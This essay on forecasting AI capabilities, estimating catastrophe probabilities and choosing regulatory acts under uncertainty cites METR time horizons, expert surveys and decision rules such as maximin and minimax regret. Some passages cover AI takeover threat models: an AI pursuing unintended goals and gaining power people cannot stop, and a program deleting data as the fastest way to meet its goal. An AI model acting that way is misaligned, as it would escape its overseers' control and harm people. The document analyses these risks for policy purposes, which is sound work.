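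In the early results, the panel repeated the tournament's error. In late 2025 it forecast the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

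A second example is the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from the research nonprofit METR. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When a new survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

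That model's horizon was still just below the median forecasts, so it didn't prove them wrong on its own. But horizons had almost eight months to grow by the remaining half hour or less needed to reach the medians. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR most recently estimated, that growth would take about three weeks.

The panel's best-known question covered a much longer period. It concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the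 seven problems, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

Under the logarithmic score, the median expert's penalty is a modest 0.51. The most confident quarter have penalties below 0.21, and the most doubtful quarter have penalties above 1.20. The experts look less accurate on timing. If the 60 percent were spread evenly over fifteen years, it would be only 4 percent a year, so an answer in the second year surprised even most people who expected a "yes". The question's wording also mattered. Alpöge guided the work, so the proof clearly counts as substantial assistance, but a question about AI working alone might still be open.

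Half the experts' medians on this question were more than 50 points apart, which is typical of the panel. Across all the forecasts where panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation to each person's own doubt and 51 percent to disagreement between people. A regulator who reads only the median misses this disagreement.

Rewording a forecast can move its headline date by a decade or so. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050. Quoting "AGI by 2050" without that condition changes the forecast, because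 the probability by 2050 is roughly 40 percent, half of the 80 percent. Once the possibility that it never happens this century is included, the chance reaches 50 percent somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation did well in the tournament, so it is natural to try it on AI itself. The most popular trend to extend is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates it. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

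When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

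If the trend continues, a horizon of *H* hours becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. Growing from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That would take 22 months, until autumn 2028, at 3.6 months per doubling, or until the middle of 2030 at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the rate. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would shift the projected date of a 2,000-hour horizon by only about four months. METR may have used more capable people to time the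 harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out.

Individual measurements are much noisier. Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), notes that METR's estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress at the current rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

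The 80 percent horizons that the expert panel forecast can fall even when a model improves. A METR researcher explained in January 2026 that the same two-parameter curve produces the 50 and 80 percent figures. Better performance on very long tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80 percent horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

A reliable trend in test scores also may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objected that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them and none involves working with anyone else. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

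OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So they succeed about half the time on company tasks of around three hours, whereas the equivalent length in METR's tests is up to 27 hours. Different models and tasks account for some of the difference. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do on its own, and that the gap has been widening when measured at an 80 percent success rate. Still, progress on the real tasks was fast. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

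The hardest assumption to be confident in is that the process behind the trend is stable. People have done most AI research so far, with growing budgets and computing power. If AI takes over much of that work, progress could speed up, and the old rate would no longer be a guide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how confident to be that the process has changed, or predict how far the change will go.

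### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts with the models that produce them, so readers can see why its dates change. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that, within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

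Some of the shift came from new data, including results for three new models, and the rest came from revised assumptions. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens any remaining wait by more than a quarter. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, though no measurement determines that requirement. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

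For this reason, the forecasters added other methods in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20, and guessed that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. But he thought current uplift could be as low as about 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030 with the same doubling time.

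Kokotajlo was impressed that methods based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him almost the same answer. But he guessed the inputs to all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they may have favored inputs that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then moved the dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under the project's most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent, which means a penalty above 3.2. As with the Olympiad, one miss doesn't refute the model, and the 1.7 is also an estimate. But the forecasters concluded that something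 in their model was probably wrong and began looking for the fault.

They also brought forward the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their methods gave these dates:

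| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but most of the methods rely on recent data from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the past year was unusual, several methods will be wrong together. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and noted that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)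 reports that these forecasts are still strongly disputed, and that critics think the METR assessment leaves out too much to settle the matter.

### Near trends and distant thresholds

A regulator can learn how far to trust forecasts of next year's AI benchmark scores, because the questions are precise and the answers are known soon. A panel that keeps guessing too low can also correct for it. The record so far suggests that a regulator should start from the trend in scores and adjust experts' median forecasts upward, while allowing for a wide margin of error.

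A distant threshold such as a superhuman AI researcher is reached once or not at all. Nobody can score the forecast until then, and deciding whether the threshold has been reached may itself require judgment. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. Some long-range questions resolve early, as the one about the Riemann hypothesis did, but the answer to one question about mathematics is little evidence of how accurate forecasts about the automation of research are.

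Near-term evidence can sometimes settle part of a dispute about the distant future. In a small pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median forecast was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts gave a median of 20.5 percent and the superforecasters 18 percent. The two groups therefore largely agreed on what such a result would imply about the pace of progress.

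The superforecasters and the experts disagreed about the consequences. For four extreme social events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5 percent and the experts' were above 18 percent. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration. If the regulator used these figures as the probability of the catastrophic state in its table, and kept the troublesome state at 10 percent, the superforecasters' figure would favor Allow and the experts' would favor Restrict.

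## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

A regulator who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still need the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Many researchers have published estimates of this probability, often called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the estimates differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people define doom as human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

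### What the numbers refer to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This was a personal estimate about future systems. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, Financial Express reports. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) wrongly gave the figure as the chance by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean a chance of only about 4 percent by the middle of 2030.

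Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher number. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, though the deaths could come later. He does not claim that his estimate is precise. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian news report, he used to say "10 to 90 percent", could not narrow the range, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle.

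Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, also gives roughly even odds, but of an AI takeover, which might leave people alive. His estimate in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) applies if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes the world will be more careful than that.

The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers on the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which used three versions of the question. One had no deadline, one added "within the next 100 years", and one asked only about a failure to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability above 10 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek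 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the next survey, from December 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel different questions in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

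| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | More than a tenth of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | More than a tenth of people die | 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

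Estimates depend as much on the deadline as on the outcome being forecast. Even with rapid progress, the panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1 percent. The outcome can also be milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify as catastrophic.

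Researchers also disagree more widely than the medians show, and the medians depend on who answers. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, according to the writer Richard Hanania. Only about a tenth of the people invited responded, and Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. Many respondents may not have studied the subject, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. People who seek the subject out tend to be more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people attending an event on the topic at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 percent on a similar question, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers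 in 2023.

A regulator needs the probability of a catastrophe under each act it could choose, but most forecasters give one figure that includes whatever they expect governments to do. A reader of Hanania's newsletter suspected that some optimistic forecasts assume a ban or strict regulation. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance if governments do nothing and a 2 percent chance if they act, and considers both courses equally likely. The forecaster will publish 6 percent. A government that finds 6 percent tolerable and therefore does nothing has accepted a 10 percent chance. The regulator's table leaves out this problem.

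### Past cases, theory and judgment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They made the argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and reissued it in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They see three ways to persuade a skeptic that a probability is right: derive it from past cases, derive it from a theory, or ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

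An estimate from past cases needs a reference class, which is a group of similar earlier events. Car insurers use the accident records of similar drivers. People have proposed several classes for AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The choice of class can also determine the estimate. Freitas Groff (2023) used other things that people have plausibly said could cause extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons, and the highest estimate in that class was 0.056 percent. A class of species that lived alongside a more capable one would suggest a much higher probability.

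Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of many sizes. People can observe the small losses and perhaps learn something about the large ones. So far the systems have estimated the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that a count of deaths from AI would be informative, because there have been too few to establish a trend and they involve today's technology, while the worry is about later technology.

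A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. Impacts become less frequent in a regular way as their energy rises, so astronomers can extend the pattern to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests, together with some physics, show roughly how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Combining the two results gives a probability of catastrophe. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that the data on asteroids can outweigh whatever belief a person started with. No comparable theory connects small AI failures to large ones. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the assumptions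 are much shakier than those about asteroids, and that the comparison doesn't address loss of control at all.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even after months of debate, a quarter of the experts gave estimates of 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the participants' written reasons as mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

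A good record on other questions can justify trusting someone's judgment, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, and short-run accuracy in the tournament had no apparent link to views on long-run risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never reports less than 1 percent. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the other forecaster would score better. This figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, a rough calculation reduces the number to about 100,000, still far more than the 38 questions the tournament had resolved.

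Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities has a reason to report one near the top, because a logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens. The second point is a weaker objection than it looks. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent has an overall probability of just over 5 percent. That figure minimizes the expected penalty and is also the correct one for an expected-utility calculation.

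Narayanan and Kapoor's philosophical argument is that a government that restricts AI coerces companies and users who may not share its fears, so it must give them reasons they can check. They do not object to companies using estimates of catastrophe risk for their own decisions, or to governments using forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the risk can't be estimated is sound against a law whose only support is a survey median. But the government shouldn't therefore act as though the probability were zero, because permitting AI development can harm people, as banning it can. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader of their essay objected, someone who thinks the risk can't be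 estimated has little basis for saying which policies would raise it.

### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Tokson accepts that extinction by AI has no precedent but argues that the parts of such a scenario do. AI already surpasses people at chess and Go, which bears on whether it will surpass them generally. On whether such a system would act against human interests, Tokson cites a program that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it because that was the fastest method. Past extinctions of species after people or invasive animals arrived bear on what might then happen to humanity. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

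An invented example shows how much this achieves. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps:

1. Someone builds AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything.
2. The AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend.
3. It gains enough power that people cannot stop it.
4. It uses that power in a way that kills most of them.

Suppose also that precedents put the probability of each of the four steps between 20 and 60 percent. The probability of the whole chain could then be anywhere from 0.16 percent (0.2⁴) to 13 percent (0.6⁴). That is an 81-fold range, although the range for each step is only threefold.

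The product reaches those extremes only if the estimates are all too low or all too high. If the errors were unrelated, and every value between 20 and 60 percent were equally likely for each step, the product would usually fall between a little under 1 percent and about 6 percent. But the errors tend to run in the same direction, since a person who expects AI to be very powerful has a reason to assign higher probabilities to the third and fourth steps as well as the first.

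The steps may also be connected. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If four steps are independent and each has a 40 percent chance, the chance of all four is 2.6 percent. But if companies have even odds of ending up in a reckless race, and each step has a 70 percent chance in a race and a 10 percent chance otherwise, the chance of all four is 12 percent, even though each step still has a 40 percent chance on average. Connections can also make later steps less likely. For example, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected early disasters to prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity could die.

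Even a correct product gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Terrorists might use an obedient AI to design a pathogen, for example, which would skip the second step. If other routes add an independent 3 percent, the total rises from 2.6 percent to 5.5 percent. Careless forecasters can also lower their estimate without learning anything new, by splitting a single route into more steps. Someone who divides each of the four steps in two and still assigns 60 percent to every step will see the result fall from 13 percent to 1.7 percent.

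Tokson is right that estimation is possible, and writing out the steps lets others see which one they dispute. This partly provides the reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But a range of 0.16 to 13 percent includes the 1.8 percent threshold between Allow and Restrict, so in this example the method doesn't settle which to choose. Tokson's own case for regulation doesn't require the method to settle this, because it rests on maximin.

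In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), writing as an outsider, describes a layered debate in which the first objections that occur to people have well-known replies, which have replies of their own. His main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he now thinks that objection belongs to the bottom layer. He has become more willing to take the danger seriously but is still "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position.

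Gowers nevertheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if such work lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the starting probability is 1 percent or 30 percent, so he can act without choosing between them. He still has to believe that the work could lower the probability by that much, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate that either.

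### When the spread matters

Disagreement about a probability doesn't affect the decision if every estimate leads to the same act. With the troublesome state still at 10 percent, Restrict is the regulator's best act when the probability of catastrophe is between about 1.8 and 55 percent. A regulator would therefore choose Restrict whether they took that probability from the median researcher in the 2024 survey or from Irving. Another reader of Hanania's newsletter thought that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, and in this table Restrict is the best act at both. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the best act would be Allow.

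A measure with a small downside can be worthwhile at probabilities of both 1 and 20 percent, even though these favor different acts. Suppose the regulator has allowed the technology and could also require developers to report serious incidents. This rule adds a loss of 1 point if the technology is benign or troublesome, and cuts the loss in a catastrophe from 1000 to 700. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, the rule adds 0.99 points of loss on average and prevents 3. At 20 percent, it adds 0.8 and prevents 60. It is worthwhile at any probability above 0.33 percent, so even the median superforecaster should accept it, though only narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that help across a range of estimates, but they want them to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. This rule would fail that test unless it had other benefits.

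Differences between probability estimates matter more for expensive measures, especially if the moderate option might not work. Irving wants a pause in AI development now, but even Irving's estimate of 50 percent doesn't make Ban the best act in the regulator's table. If the pessimistic engineers are right, however, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 900 despite the safeguards, Allow is best up to about 8.5 percent and Ban is best above that. The tournament experts' 3 percent then favors Allow and the surveyed researchers' 10 percent favors Ban, whereas both favored Restrict before. Engineers can test some safeguards, so the regulator may learn more by asking them for evidence than by asking forecasters for more precise estimates.

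## Rules for choosing when probabilities are missing or disputed

If tests of the safeguards are inconclusive, the regulator will have to choose without a probability that everybody accepts. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some use only the payoffs, and others use a range of probabilities.

### Rules that use only the payoffs

Maximin selects Ban in the regulator's table because Ban's worst outcome is 0, against −60 for Restrict and −1000 for Allow. Maximax selects Allow because Allow's best outcome is 100, against 80 for Restrict and 0 for Ban.

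Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes, so people who can't agree whether a catastrophe is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a lost benefit can still apply it if they agree that the catastrophe is worse. For the same reason, the rule ignores how much benefit caution gives up. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957), a textbook, gives an example that critics use. One act yields either 0 or 100, depending on the state, and another yields 1 in both states. Maximin selects the certain 1, and would still select the certain payoff if it shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million.

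Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, counts forgone benefits. An act's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. For example, if the technology is benign, and banning it yields 0 while allowing it yields 100, the regret of banning it is 100.

| Regret | Benign | Troublesome | Catastrophic | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 10 | 1000 | 1000 |
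| Restrict | 20 | 0 | 60 | **60** |
| Ban | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects Restrict because its largest possible regret is smaller than that of any other option. The rule requires differences in utility to be meaningful, and the statistician Herman Chernoff doubted that they measure regret. Getting a utility of 3 when 5 was available may not be as regrettable as getting 9 when 11 was available.

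The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between maximin and maximax, also in 1951. Hurwicz's rule gives the worst outcome of each act a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and gives the best outcome the remaining weight, 1 − *a*. The scores are:

- Allow: 100(1 − *a*) − 1000*a* = 100 − 1100*a*
- Restrict: 80(1 − *a*) − 60*a* = 80 − 140*a*
- Ban: 0

Allow has the highest score when *a* is below about 0.02, Restrict when *a* is between 0.02 and about 0.57, and Ban when *a* is higher. To find their own *a*, people can imagine an act that yields 1 in one state and 0 in another, and ask what certain payoff would be equally good. In Luce and Raiffa's example, someone who answers 3/8 has an *a* of 5/8, because the act's score is 1 − *a*. That person would ban the technology, while someone who answers 1/2 would restrict it.

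The weight *a* represents an attitude toward bad outcomes, not a probability. In this table, however, it has the same effect as assigning a probability of *a* to the catastrophic state and 1 − *a* to the benign state. A regulator who can't defend a 1 percent probability of catastrophe may find it no easier to defend setting *a* at 0.01.

### Opponents and nature

Maximin comes from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose an opponent could choose the column in the regulator's table and wanted the regulator to do as badly as possible. The opponent would choose catastrophe, and the regulator's best reply is Ban. The opponent can't push the payoff below 0 if the regulator chooses Ban. Neither side can do better by switching, so each has a good reason to expect the other's choice.

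In some games a player can improve on the best guaranteed payoff by choosing at random. If one act yields 0 and 1 in the two states, and another yields 1 and 0, either act guarantees only 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an average of 1/2, because the opponent can't predict the toss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if players may randomize, every zero-sum game with finitely many options has a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other.

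From 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald applied the same idea to problems without an opponent. For example, a factory inspector must accept or reject a batch of parts after testing a few, without knowing what share of the batch is defective. For each inspection plan, the inspector can work out the average loss at every possible share of defects, and then choose the plan whose largest average loss is smallest. The inspector would choose the same plan if an opponent were setting the share of defects to make the average loss as large as possible.

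Luce and Raiffa think that this picture of "a diabolical Miss Nature" is often misleading. An opponent deliberately selects the state that is worst for the chooser, but nature has no such motive. In the regulator's table, allowing a technology doesn't make it dangerous. Some threats do involve an opponent, such as a saboteur who waits until many people depend on the technology. But a saboteur may fail, and maximin gives that possibility no weight. Luce and Raiffa add that maximin isn't unwise just because the analogy with games fails, since extreme caution may suit some situations. Several philosophers defend maximin only for special cases.

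### Conditions that no rule can meet together

One can also compare rules by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and checking which rules meet them. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND memorandum that he later published in 1954. He examined maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state an equal probability. All four rules meet six of his ten conditions but differ on the other four. For example, they all rank acts consistently, ignore how the states are labelled, and prefer an act that does better than another in every state.

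| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz's rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New act:** adding an act does not change the ranking of the others | Meets | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| **Bonus:** adding the same amount to every payoff in one state does not change the ranking | Meets | Breaks | Breaks | Meets |
| **Duplicate state:** splitting a state into two with identical payoffs does not change the ranking | Breaks | Meets | Meets | Meets |
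| **Mixing:** if two acts are equally good, a coin toss between them is no worse than either | Meets | Meets | Breaks | Meets |

Assigning equal probabilities violated the duplicate-state condition in the earlier example, because splitting the catastrophic state into three changed the selected act from Restrict to Ban.

Maximin violates the bonus condition. Suppose the regulator owns a ticket that pays 100 in the catastrophic state, whichever act it chooses. The payoffs in that state become −900 for Allow, 40 for Restrict and 100 for Ban. Restrict's worst payoff is now 40, while Ban's is still the 0 it gets in the other two states. Maximin therefore switches from Ban to Restrict, although the ticket pays the same under both. Hurwicz's rule with an *a* of 0.6 makes the same switch. The ticket doesn't affect minimax regret, because it raises each act's payoff and the best available payoff equally,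 leaving every regret unchanged.

Luce and Raiffa find the bonus condition more persuasive than the defense they present for the switch. According to that defense, a cautious person may reasonably give more weight to whichever state looks worse, and a large enough bonus can change which state that is.

Luce and Raiffa object that Hurwicz's rule can score a coin toss between two top-scoring acts below either act, even though the toss always ends with one of them. Suppose there are three states, and each act yields 1 in a different state and 0 in the other two. If *a*, the weight on the worst outcome, is 1/4, both acts score 3/4. The toss yields an average of 1/2 in two of the states and 0 in the third, so it scores only 3/8. Hurwicz might reply that an optimist enjoys looking forward to a full prize more than to an even chance of one, but Luce and Raiffa consider this a weak defense.

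Milnor's results apply to every possible rule, not just these four. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates them precisely. If a rule ranks acts consistently, ignores labels, prefers an act that does better in every state, and meets the new-act and bonus conditions, it must give every state the same probability. But equal probabilities break the duplicate-state condition, so no rule can meet the full list.

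Anyone who accepts the rest of the list therefore has to choose which condition to give up. Giving up only the duplicate-state condition leaves equal probabilities, and giving up only the bonus condition leaves maximin. Minimax regret remains if someone weakens the new-act condition to cover only new acts that an existing act matches or beats in every state.

Combining the rules by majority may not settle the choice. Luce and Raiffa describe a person who compares acts in pairs and prefers whichever act ranks higher under most of three rules: maximin, Hurwicz's rule and equal probabilities. They construct an example in which this person prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*, so the method doesn't select any of the three.

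### How an added option reverses a ranking

Adding an option can change which act minimax regret selects, even if the rule would never select the new option. Suppose the regulator could also ban the technology and develop an expensive defense against it. If the technology proved catastrophic, other countries would buy the defense, giving the regulator a net gain of 50. In the other two states, nobody would want it, and the regulator would lose 200. Adding this act, Defend, raises the best available payoff in the catastrophic state from 0 to 50.

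| Regret | Benign | Troublesome | Catastrophic | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 10 | 1050 | 1050 |
| Restrict | 20 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Ban | 100 | 50 | 50 | **100** |
| Defend | 300 | 250 | 0 | 300 |

Adding Defend to the options raises Restrict's largest regret from 60 to 110. Ban's stays at 100 because it occurs in the benign state, so minimax regret now selects Ban. If Defend later proves impossible, a regulator following the rule has to go back to Restrict. A lobbyist who favors a ban could exploit this by persuading the regulator to consider Defend, without wanting anyone to choose it.

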